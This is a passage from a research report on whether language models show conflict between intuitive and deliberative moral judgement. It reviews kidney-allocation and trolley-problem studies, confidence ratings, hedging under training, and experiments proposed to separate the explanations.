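The researchers then replaced the coin flip with other ways of not choosing: both patients deserve the kidney, neither does, the patients are too similar, or more information is needed. The models still rarely took the third option, though the wording made some difference for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. No wording described a conflict, such as each patient having the stronger claim in some respect, so the experiment doesn't show whether models would choose an option that did.

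Other changes to the set-up had little effect or produced coin flips that are hard to interpret:

- Changing the order of the scenarios or swapping the two patients made almost no difference.
- When the researchers removed the earlier answers from the conversation, Gemini 1.5 Pro always flipped the coin in two scenarios, and DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 always did in one. The patients in these scenarios differed only in how much they drank, so there was no trade-off between attributes.
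- At a temperature of 2, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 flipped the coin almost every time. They also produced a lot of gibberish, and the researchers resampled until they got a clear decision, so this is poor evidence of moral indecision.

A model can also avoid the coin when its choices are evenly split. In one forced-choice scenario, two patients differed only in their number of dependents, with one having one and the other two. Gemini 1.5 Pro split its answers 48/52 at the default temperature. In ten runs each at temperatures of 0 and 2, it split them 5 to 5 and 4 to 6, but it never used the coin at either of those temperatures when it was available. Its choice entropy was close to the maximum, while its rate of indecision was zero. The split isn't a clear sign of moral conflict, because the only difference between the patients favoured one of them.

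The forced choices do show slight signs of conflict. In four of the 14 scenarios, most people's preferences would favour one patient on one attribute and the other patient on another. The published figures imply that models departed from their own usual choice about 4% of the time in these four scenarios and about 2% of the time in the other ten. This calculation leaves out Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose figures seem to be out of order because they show it always preferring a 55-year-old to an otherwise identical 32-year-old. The difference depends on a few cases, such as DeepSeek R1's 35/65 split between a 32-year-old with two dependents and an 18-year-old with none.

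### Training models to be indecisive

Dickerson and colleagues also fine-tuned four open models, with 4 to 27 billion parameters, on decisions from 132 people. They trained the models on 30 decisions from each person, 3,960 in all, and tested them on another ten from each. None of the models ever flipped the coin before fine-tuning, but a substantial share of their answers were coin flips afterwards.

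The fine-tuned models often flipped the coin in different cases than people did. More than 60% of the models' coin flips were in cases where the person had picked a patient, and the models missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped the coin. If people flip the coin 30% of the time, as in the earlier study, about 70% of the coin flips by a model choosing at random would be wrong, so the fine-tuned models may have done little better than chance.

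The test was hard, however, because each person had judged a different set of pairs and the prompt described the patients but not the person. Even a perfect model of the population could not have predicted which individuals would refuse to choose. With the coin as an option, the best of the four models, Qwen3 14B, improved from 45% to 66% overall accuracy, about the same as a simple decision tree trained on the same data (64%).

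Giving the larger models examples in the prompt helped much less. The researchers showed them 20 of one person's decisions and asked them to predict that person's next 20. Accuracy changed by between −5 and +7 percentage points compared with no examples, and no model got above 55%. A decision tree fitted to the same 20 decisions reached 71%, so the decisions contained a learnable pattern.

These results show that training on a few thousand examples can make a model indecisive much more often without teaching it when people are indecisive. A model's overall rate of indecision may therefore reflect its training more than moral conflict.

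### Confidence ratings for 31 trolley problems

If hedging reflects doubt, answers that avoid choosing should come with lower confidence ratings. Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) provide data for a small test of this in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*. They gave the model 31 versions of the trolley problem, each with five lives against one. Fifteen versions changed how the bystander diverts the trolley, and the other 16 kept the lever but changed who the people were, for example to five children and one elderly person. The model answered freely at a temperature of 0.5 and rated its confidence out of 10.

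The researchers counted a response as a verdict only if it clearly recommended an action. Responses that presented the arguments, or attributed a conclusion to "most people" or to utilitarianism, counted as having no definite choice. Sorting the published ratings by type of answer gives:

| Answer | Responses | Rated 9 | Rated 8 | Rated 7 | Rated 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sacrifice the one | 19 | 9 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 8.47 |
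| Do nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 8.00 |
| No definite choice | 11 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 7.36 |

Responses that don't make a choice have lower ratings. Every response rated 9 gave a firm verdict, and every response rated below 8 failed to choose. Randomly reshuffling the 31 ratings would produce a separation this clean only about once in 2,700 tries, although this calculation tests a pattern that was found by looking at the same data.

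Separating firm verdicts from responses without a choice also explains why average confidence was lower when the people's identities varied (7.81) than when the mechanism varied (8.33). Firm verdicts averaged about 8.4 in both sets, so the whole difference comes from responses without a choice, which were more common in the identity versions and had lower ratings there.

A single rating is much less informative. Seven of the 11 responses without a choice had a confidence rating of 8 out of 10, which was also the most common rating for firm verdicts. It isn't clear what that rating means when the model makes no choice. It might refer to the quality of the analysis, or 8 might be the number the model usually writes.

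Hedging also corresponds only loosely to moral conflict. The model made no definite choice in the ordinary lever case, but it firmly recommended saving the five when that required lying to the conductor, bribing a bystander or using a hypnotic trigger. Each of those methods adds a moral reason against intervening.

When the choice was between five strangers and the user's sibling, the model did not choose and rated its confidence at 7. When it was between five members of the user's family and one stranger, the model again did not choose and its rating fell to 6, even though both family loyalty and the number of lives favoured pulling the lever.

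Dasdan and colleagues kept only one response per prompt, so any of these contrasts could be due to chance. They coded the responses with AI assistance and without an independent human coder, and marked several as borderline. They suggest that post-training may have taught the model to be cautious when a question compares named social groups, but did not test this explanation.

### Does a rating of 8 mean 80%?

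Even without an answer key, researchers can check a model's stated confidence against its own consistency. Suppose a model refuses to push the stranger in 80 of 100 sampled answers and pushes him in the other 20. If its ratings reflect its choice probabilities, they should be around 8 out of 10 when it refuses and much lower when it pushes. If it gives an 8 in both cases, the rating doesn't measure how likely the model was to choose that verdict.

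A model's stated confidence is probably a poor guide to how often it would give the same verdict if asked again. The model usually writes its confidence rating after its verdict, so the verdict is part of the input when it computes the rating. If an unlikely draw leads the model to choose pushing the man in the footbridge dilemma, it then rates a text in which pushing is the answer. If that text also contains a confident argument for pushing, a high rating is the likely continuation, even if the model would rarely write that argument.

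Another problem is that the Llama model used only ratings from 6 to 9, so it never gave a 5, the obvious rating for an even split. A researcher could still check whether its ratings rise and fall with choice probability across dilemmas, even if an 8 doesn't mean 80%.

Neither Dasdan and colleagues nor Madur reported this comparison for moral dilemmas. One response per prompt is not enough to estimate a choice probability, and Madur's three answers per mode are only slightly better. A useful test would need token probabilities or dozens of samples, with the confidence rating recorded for each.

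Asking for the rating in a separate conversation, before the model has given a verdict, would also help. The researcher could ask the model how likely it is to recommend pushing and compare its reply with the sampled answers. A close match would suggest that the model can report its own tendencies. If the match is good only when the rating follows the verdict, it might come from the style of the text the model has just written.

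### How training and prompts change hedging

Hedging can change a great deal while a model's preference between the verdicts stays the same. To see why, treat a hedged answer as a third option alongside "push" and "refuse", each with its own score $z$. By the formula that turns scores into probabilities, the odds between the two verdicts are:

$$\frac{P(\text{refuse})}{P(\text{push})} = e^{(z_{\text{refuse}} - z_{\text{push}})/T}$$

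The score for hedging does not appear, so post-training that raises only this score takes probability from both verdicts in proportion. The figures in this example are invented:

| Situation | Hedge | Refuse | Push | Odds of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training for balanced answers | 10% | 72% | 18% | 4 to 1 |
| After training for balanced answers | 70% | 24% | 6% | 4 to 1 |
| Either model, counting only the verdicts | – | 80% | 20% | 4 to 1 |

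A user would find the second model much less decisive, although it favours refusing just as strongly as before. Training that rewards decisive replies would have the opposite effect, and the first model would seem to have resolved a conflict when it had only stopped hedging its answers.

Real training seldom changes only how often a model hedges. Fine-tuning on the kidney decisions made models more indecisive, but it also made them choose the lighter drinker more often. A forced-choice prompt may not reveal a model's original odds of choosing one option over the other, either. Ignoring the hedged answers leaves those odds unchanged by definition, but rewriting the prompt gives the model a new input and can change every score. The kidney study found a similar difference among people. Among those who could flip a coin, 89% of the votes for a patient went to the more popular one, compared with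 83% when everyone had to choose.

Llama 3.1 8B, which was tested in both studies, illustrates how much the answer format may matter. In the kidney test, where it had to reply with one of three listed options, it never chose to flip the coin before fine-tuning. In the free-text trolley answers, it failed to make a definite choice in 11 of 31 cases. The dilemmas were different, so format may not explain the whole gap, but either result alone would give a misleading idea of how readily the model commits to a choice.

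### Hedging under a fixed prompt

Hedging can still be a useful marker despite these problems. If a researcher uses one model and one prompt format, the training and instructions are the same for every dilemma. These shared factors can explain why the model hedges a lot in general. Without some further assumption, they can't explain why it hedges in, say, 60% of its answers to a dilemma and 10% of its answers to the no-conflict control. Psychologists rely on the same kind of comparison when they interpret people's confidence ratings.

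Training might also have made the model cautious about particular subjects. Its hedging would then vary between dilemmas under a fixed prompt without tracking conflict. A good control would therefore keep the subject the same. In one trolley version, pulling the lever saves five citizens of the user's country but kills one foreign visitor. In a control, the trolley would be heading for the visitor, and pulling the lever would kill the five citizens instead. The number of lives and the prohibition on killing would then both favour leaving the lever alone. Hedging caused by conflict should decrease in the control, while hedging caused by caution about nationality should stay about the same.

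The kidney study contains most of the material for a similar test. In a separate forced-choice experiment, Dickerson and colleagues described eight patients who were young or old, rare or frequent drinkers, and either otherwise healthy or in remission from skin cancer. They compared every pair, 28 in all. Twelve pairs differ in exactly two attributes. In six of these, one patient has both advantages, as when a young, rare drinker competes with an old, frequent drinker, and in the other six each patient has one.

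Offering a coin flip in all 12 cases would show whether models are more indecisive when the patients' advantages conflict. Patients with one advantage each also tend to be closer in overall merit, so the test would also need some nearly identical pairs. If models flip the coin because the patients differ little, they should do so most often for those pairs, whereas if conflict is the cause, coin flips should be most common when each patient has a large advantage of a different kind.

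## What the presence or absence of these signs can show

We need to specify what kind of split between intuition and deliberation we mean before we can count a conflict marker as evidence of it. The split could be between mechanisms within the network, between ways of using the network, or between considerations the network represents while computing a single answer. A marker that is good evidence for one kind of split may be weak evidence for the others.

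### Three meanings of a split

| Claim | Meaning | Markers that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Two mechanisms | Separate parts of the system produce a quick response and a revision, so damage to one part could spare the other | None of the usual markers alone; the test is to disable parts of the network |
| Two modes | One mechanism gives different answers at once and after writing out reasons | Verdict flips between instant and thinking mode; reversals within a trace |
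| Two representations | During one pass through the network, the activations carry considerations for opposite verdicts | Probes and steering; choice entropy compared with a no-conflict control |

Stated confidence and hedging are weak evidence for all three claims, because training directly shapes what a model writes about its own certainty.

Engineers can deliberately build a system with two mechanisms. *Partial Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) describes one called PREGU, which generates text normally while tracking the entropy of each next token. When the entropy exceeds a threshold, PREGU interrupts generation and starts an auxiliary reasoning procedure. Removing that procedure would leave ordinary generation running. Standard language models are not designed with such a monitor, although training might have produced something that works like one.

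The claim about two modes is interesting only if it means that reasoning changes verdicts in a consistent direction, as if correcting them. It is trivially true if it means only that a user can switch reasoning on.

Psychologists have long argued over whether two representations imply two mechanisms. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), Sloman argued in 1996 that people can hold two contradictory beliefs at once, as when someone accepts the answer a logical rule gives but still feels drawn to another. He thought only two separate systems could explain this. Osman objected that a single system whose representations vary by degree fits the evidence equally well. The same objection applies to opposed directions in a model's activations. *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure* (2026) similarly argues that theories of two memory systems often fail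 to clearly separate the structure of representations from the processes that use them.

### Language models as System 1 and System 2

The best-known attempt to apply dual-process theory to language models used puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) gave 150 short mathematical puzzles and 50 trick questions to ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4. They also tested 455 people on four items each. In one puzzle, a colony of bats doubles in size every day and fills a cave in 60 days. When was the cave half full? The tempting answer is day 30, but the correct answer is day 59.

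| Mathematical puzzles | Tempting wrong answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 55% | 38% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 80% | 5% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 15% | 59% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 0% | 96% |

Hagendorff and colleagues compare the production of each word to System 1 because it takes one automatic pass through the network. They hold that these models have no built-in System 2, but that a model can use its own text as a notepad and perform the function of System 2 through a series of System-1-like steps. In this report's terms, their claim is about two modes of one mechanism.

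Writing out their reasoning helped the models less than this account might suggest. When the researchers asked for the shortest possible answer with no explanation, ChatGPT-4's accuracy fell only from 95% to 88%, and ChatGPT-3.5's did not change significantly. They concluded that the newer models had well-developed intuitions.

That conclusion depends on defining every immediate answer as a product of System 1. Under that definition, an immediate answer can only be evidence of good intuition, if it is right, or poor intuition, if it is wrong. An earlier version of the study, *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023), left open whether the newer models' success came from logical intuitions or from deliberate reasoning.

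Later work distinguishes System 1 from System 2 in other ways. *From System 1 to System 2* (2025), a survey, classifies models. Ordinary ones resemble System 1, while reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 emulate System 2. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) classifies tasks. A task counts as System 1 if models fail at it mainly because they lack knowledge, and as System 2 if models that have the knowledge still make reasoning errors. Both classifications could be useful even if every model had only one mechanism.

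*Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) also uses the two labels but warns against reading much psychology into them. It suggests that step-by-step text may help simply because each small step makes the correct answer more probable. More reasoning does not always help. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) cites research in which long reasoning made decisions worse, and *Not an Illusion but a Manifestation* uses research on how people disengage from mental effort to interpret the failure of reasoning models on very complex problems. If a dual-process theory can describe both the success and the failure of reasoning, it must make some further prediction before anyone can test it.

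Moral dilemmas are harder to interpret than the bat-and-ball puzzle, where the tempting answer is known in advance and is wrong. Calling refusal the intuitive answer to the footbridge dilemma assumes Greene's theory, and the evidence from honesty dilemmas suggests that a model's immediate answers can lean the opposite way from people's.

### The case that absence means no split

Suppose a model refuses with near certainty to push the stranger, gives the same verdict however long it reasons, never reverses within a trace, and is just as sure about the no-conflict control. The best argument that it has no split between intuition and reflection is based on how it computes an answer. Deliberation takes people time and effort, so it makes sense for them to respond quickly at first and only occasionally correct that response by deliberating. A standard network runs the same sequence of layers for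 every token, whatever the task. The five lives and the prohibition on killing are both in the prompt, so one calculation can take account of both without a second process having to override the first.

The analogy with humans gives little reason to expect separate intuitive and reflective processes in a language model, so signs of conflict are the main reason to believe in them. If those signs are absent too, we don't need a second process to explain the model's behavior.

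This argument is strong against two modes. If a model's choice probabilities are the same with and without reasoning across many varied dilemmas, its moral verdicts show no difference between modes. It is weaker against two mechanisms, because a fixed amount of computation can still include a revision. A network with 80 layers could form a response by layer 30 and change it by layer 60, and it would do the same amount of work on every token. (The probe results so far don't establish such an order.)

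The argument is even weaker against two representations, because one consideration can outweigh the other. If harm to the victim counts heavily enough, the model will refuse almost every time in both the dilemma and the control, and sampled answers will probably not show that the number of lives affects its odds of pushing.

### How a split could stay hidden

A more sensitive measurement would solve that problem, but not that of familiarity. The footbridge case presumably appears many times in models' training text, along with a great deal of commentary. A model that has learned a standard answer can give it without reacting to the harm or counting lives, much as a lecturer who has taught the case for twenty years may answer without hesitation.

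A little exposure to a type of puzzle can largely remove a strong tempting answer, even without written reasoning. In Hagendorff and colleagues' tests, the exposure came from examples in the prompt rather than the training data. Two solved puzzles of the "five machines make five widgets" type raised GPT-3-davinci-003's accuracy on that type from 2% to 92%. For puzzles like the one about the price of a bat and a ball, 30 examples raised it from 0% to 78%. Small changes of wording had a similar effect. Hagendorff and Fabi found that the same model solved every bat-and-ball puzzle once they removed the phrase "more than", although this also made the puzzles simpler.

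Post-training can also remove the markers. If raters prefer settled answers, training may remove the visible doubt without removing the competing representations. *Reasoning on a Spectrum* (2025) aligned models towards System 1 or System 2 responses, which shows that training can affect how quick or deliberative an answer looks.

Finally, a split need not produce doubt. The two processes may agree, or one may dominate whenever both are active, as a dual-process theorist would presumably say happens when people consider the transplant case. PREGU is a clearer example. If the entropy of every token stays below PREGU's threshold, the auxiliary reasoning never starts and the output is the same as an ordinary model's. A researcher who tested PREGU only on such prompts would find no sign of a split, even though the system has one.

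### How far absence should change our minds

Bayes' rule turns these considerations into a rough estimate. It multiplies the odds before a test by the ratio of how probable the result is under each hypothesis:

$$\frac{P(\text{no split} \mid \text{absent})}{P(\text{split} \mid \text{absent})} = \frac{P(\text{no split})}{P(\text{split})} \times \frac{P(\text{absent} \mid \text{no split})}{P(\text{absent} \mid \text{split})}$$

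The absence of these signs is some evidence against a split between intuition and reflection, but it falls well short of refuting one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model is equally likely to have a split or not. A model with a split fails to show the signs with probability 0.4, because of training, familiarity or coarse measurement. A model without one fails to show them with probability 0.7, and shows them with probability 0.3 because of noise, difficulty or imitation. If the signs are absent, the odds in favour of no split become 0.7/0.4, or 1.75 to 1, and the probability of no split rises from 0.50 to 0.64.

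| Result | Probability given a split | Probability given no split | Probability of no split afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markers absent | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.64 |
| Markers present | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.33 |
| Markers absent in a model trained to sound certain | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.53 |
| Five independent markers all absent | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.94 |

The five markers in the last row are easy to measure but far from independent. A model with very lopsided choice probabilities will have low entropy, few flips and few reversals, all for the same reason. The absence of all five markers may therefore be little more informative than the absence of one, in which case the correct figure would be closer to 0.64 than to 0.94.

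The probabilities also depend on whether we mean a split between two modes or between two mechanisms. The chance of seeing no flips despite a real difference could be quite low for two modes, if the researcher uses many dilemmas and reads the token probabilities. It could be high for two mechanisms, because they may nearly always agree.

### The converse error

The presence of the markers is just as easy to overinterpret, because a model could show all of them without a quick response competing with a slower one. If 60% of the people who write about some dilemma refuse the sacrifice, a model that only predicts how human writing continues might refuse 60% of the time, for an entropy of 0.97 bits. It would hedge and give low confidence ratings because people who write about such cases hedge and admit doubt. Its reasoning would go back and forth if its training text did, so token forcing might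 find reversals. A probe could find both moral topics in its activations because both are in the story.

Models seem to learn attitudes to thinking from text, as well as attitudes to killing. *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition* tested ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 with an experiment in which people had rated deliberation more highly than intuition. The models showed the same preference, and their average ratings differed from people's by only 0.62 and 0.44 points on an 11-point scale. The paper suggests they learned this preference from their training text. A model that has learned to value careful thought might well write "let me consider the other side" whether or not its verdict is open to change.

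A difficult question can produce most of the same signs even when intuition and reflection don't disagree. If a model has to multiply two six-digit numbers without writing out the steps, its probability is likely to be spread over many answers, and it may well give a different answer when it can write them out. We wouldn't infer from this that an intuition about the product was competing with a calculation. Single-process accounts of human judgement likewise hold that slow and doubtful answers to dilemmas can come from difficulty alone.

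### Emotion words and inherited intuitions

A subtler argument from training text accepts dual-process theory's claim that people have gut reactions, which presumably left traces in the moral writing that models learn from. A model could learn those traces as statistical associations and give verdicts shaped by human intuition without having an intuitive process of its own. Saim and Jiang (2026) make this argument in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* and test it by adding emotions to moral situations.

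They took 4,678 situations from a Reddit forum, about which people's moral views were divided, and had GPT-5.1 write two new versions of each. One version added a positive emotion and the other a negative one, with the action unchanged. For example, the narrator buys a puppy from a breeder instead of adopting one from a shelter, either "feeling joy" or "feeling remorse". Seven models rated how acceptable each version was, from 1 to 7. The table gives the average change from the original:

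| Model | Positive emotion | Negative emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 |

Saim and Jiang report that positive emotions raised acceptability ratings and negative ones lowered them, but only four of the seven models showed both effects. The smallest models' ratings shifted the most. Some emotions had the opposite effect from the one expected, with remorse raising ratings and relief lowering them.

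A second test used 1,008 claims about what people deserve, in groups of four similar sentences. For example, it is reasonable to expect your boyfriend to take you to dinner because it is your anniversary, but not because you cheated on him. Adding an emotion sometimes led models to rate the unreasonable claims above the reasonable ones. This happened in 20% of groups for Llama-3.1-8B with negative emotions, but in 3 to 4% of groups for GPT-5.1.

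These results are poor evidence for an intuitive process. Psychologists who induce an emotion usually try to change how the person making the judgement feels. Here the narrator feels the emotion, so it is part of the case being judged. Someone who feels remorse has recognised a possible wrong, and a careful judge might reasonably take that into account. The reversals in the second test are harder to defend, since joy does not make it reasonable to expect dinner after cheating, but they could be simple mistakes by small models.

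The human comparison complicates the inheritance argument further. Four annotators rated 100 of the Reddit situations in all three versions. Their average was 3.82 for the originals, 4.02 with a positive emotion and 4.07 with a negative one. If models learned the pattern that Saim and Jiang report from people, it is odd that only one annotator showed it. People may write about emotion differently from how they judge it. The annotators also saw every version of a situation, whereas the models rated each version separately, so the annotators might have noticed that only the emotion had changed and tried to be consistent. Four people may also be too few. Two of the models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen-3-30B, rated both emotional versions above the original, as the annotators did on average.

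The study shows that wording can shift a model's moral ratings, and that the shift depends on which emotion the wording names. This fits the claim that models absorb associations from human writing, but an association between remorse and forgiveness can be part of a single process just as easily as a separate, quick one.

### The facsimile problem

A model can produce text that looks like moral deliberation without the competence that such text would indicate in a person. *Think Before You Lie* calls this the "facsimile problem" and cites Haas and colleagues, who published a proposal for testing moral competence in *Nature* in 2026. UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of a university where one of the paper's authors teaches philosophy, explains the underlying distinction between moral *performance*, which is producing appropriate answers, and moral *competence*, which is producing them on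 the basis of morally relevant considerations.

A model can do well on familiar test questions without being competent, so Haas and colleagues call for questions that models have not seen. They also worry about brittleness. In one study they cite, models gave different and sometimes opposite answers to the same questions when the format changed from multiple choice to brief open-ended replies. To address this, they propose varying both relevant and irrelevant details. For example, a competent model should judge a lie to one's spouse more acceptable if it protects a surprise party, but its judgment should not depend on whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday.

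The same test applies to conflict markers. If adding a sixth person to the main track makes a model less certain, and changing the trolley's colour does so by the same amount, the model's uncertainty has little to do with the moral considerations. A lack of doubt can also be imitation, since a model that has learned to sound resolute will show no doubt even when the considerations are closely balanced.

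A model can be competent by this definition without having two distinct mechanisms, if a single process weighs the right considerations. A model with two mechanisms could also be incompetent, if both responded to superficial features of the text. Evidence that a model's hesitation depends on the morally relevant facts would therefore support the claim that two considerations are competing, but it wouldn't show whether one mechanism or two had weighed them.

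### An experiment to separate the explanations

A good test would begin with stories written after the models' training and kept unpublished until the test was over. Suppose fire-suppressing gas is about to flood a laboratory on an Antarctic base, where it will kill five people. A technician can redirect it into a storeroom, where it will kill one. The no-conflict control puts one person in the laboratory and five in the storeroom.

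Some controls also need to be difficult. For example, a story could leave out how many people are in each room, so that the reader has to work it out from a staff rota. Researchers could match the dilemmas and controls for difficulty by asking the model factual questions, such as how many people will die if the technician does nothing, and keeping sets of dilemmas and controls on which it is equally accurate.

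To separate moral conflict from copied disagreement, they would first ask people for their own verdicts and then choose stories of four kinds:

| | Most people agree | People disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Weighty principles clash | A case like the transplant | A case like the footbridge |
| No weighty clash | A no-conflict control | A dispute about etiquette |

If the signs come from conflict between intuition and reflection, they should be stronger in the upper row than in the lower one. If they come from disagreement in the training text, they should be stronger in the right column than in the left.

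The researchers would run these stories on checkpoints of one open model, saved before and after each stage of post-training. They would measure the choice probabilities before any reasoning and after 1, 4, 16 and 64 sentences of it, using irrelevant text of the same length as a comparison. If an effect appeared in the early checkpoints but not in the final one, they could attribute its absence to post-training, and the finished model might still have a split between intuition and reflection. They could then look for the same effect in the activations to learn whether post-training had removed the competing representations or only their influence on the answer.

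The hardest part is finding an intervention that affects one process and spares the other. Psychologists use a memory load for this, but extra text may not affect a model in the same way. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026) gave models arithmetic to do alongside questions about sentences. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3 and Gemma-3 generally became less accurate, but their accuracy fell no further than it did in a "noisy" version of the single task. We therefore can't attribute the drop in these models to doing two things at once.

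It would be better to weaken selected parts of the network. Researchers could use one set of stories to find parts that affect immediate verdicts and parts that affect the change after reasoning, and then test their effects on a different set. Suppose the unaltered model refuses the sacrifice 80% of the time at once and 40% of the time after reasoning. Invented results for two mechanisms might look like this:

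| Intervention | Refusals at once | Refusals after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 40% |
| Weaken the parts behind the quick response | 45% | 40% |
| Weaken the parts behind the revision | 80% | 78% |
| Weaken random parts of the same size | 79% | 41% |

The third row alone would not show that separate mechanisms produce immediate and reflective judgements. A model needs some attention heads to read its own reasoning. Weakening them would stop any revision but spare immediate answers, even if one mechanism made every moral judgement. Researchers would have to check whether the same damage also stopped the model from using a fact written earlier in the story. The second row would be more persuasive, because if a single mechanism produced both verdicts, the model should not lose one and keep the other.

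The hypotheses then make different predictions:

| Hypothesis | Immediate answers | Longer reasoning | Weakening parts of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two mechanisms | Extra doubt in dilemmas is possible but not necessary | Verdicts shift in a consistent direction, mainly in dilemmas | One intervention changes immediate verdicts and spares reasoned ones; another does the reverse |
| Two modes of one mechanism | No particular pattern | Verdicts shift in a consistent direction, mainly in dilemmas | Damage that changes immediate judgements also changes reasoned ones |
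| Two representations in one pass | Less certainty in dilemmas than in equally difficult controls | No consistent shift needed | Weakening the signal for lives saved makes acting less likely in dilemmas and more likely in controls |
| Difficulty only | Equal certainty in dilemmas and equally difficult controls | Similar changes in both | Similar effects on both |
| Copied disagreement | Certainty follows how much people disagree, whether or not principles clash | Verdicts move towards whatever people usually conclude in writing | No separate signals for the two principles |

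Some of these hypotheses can be true together. A model could represent both considerations in one pass and also revise its verdict when it reasons, so evidence that it has two representations would not be evidence against it having two modes.

A negative result would also be stronger evidence than it is now. If the experiment missed a real split only 10% of the time, and a model without a split tested negative 70% of the time, a negative result would shift even odds to 7 to 1 against a split, or a probability of about 0.88 that the model has none. Achieving that 10% miss rate would depend mainly on the search for parts to weaken, because two mechanisms could share most of their components and differ only in how they use them.
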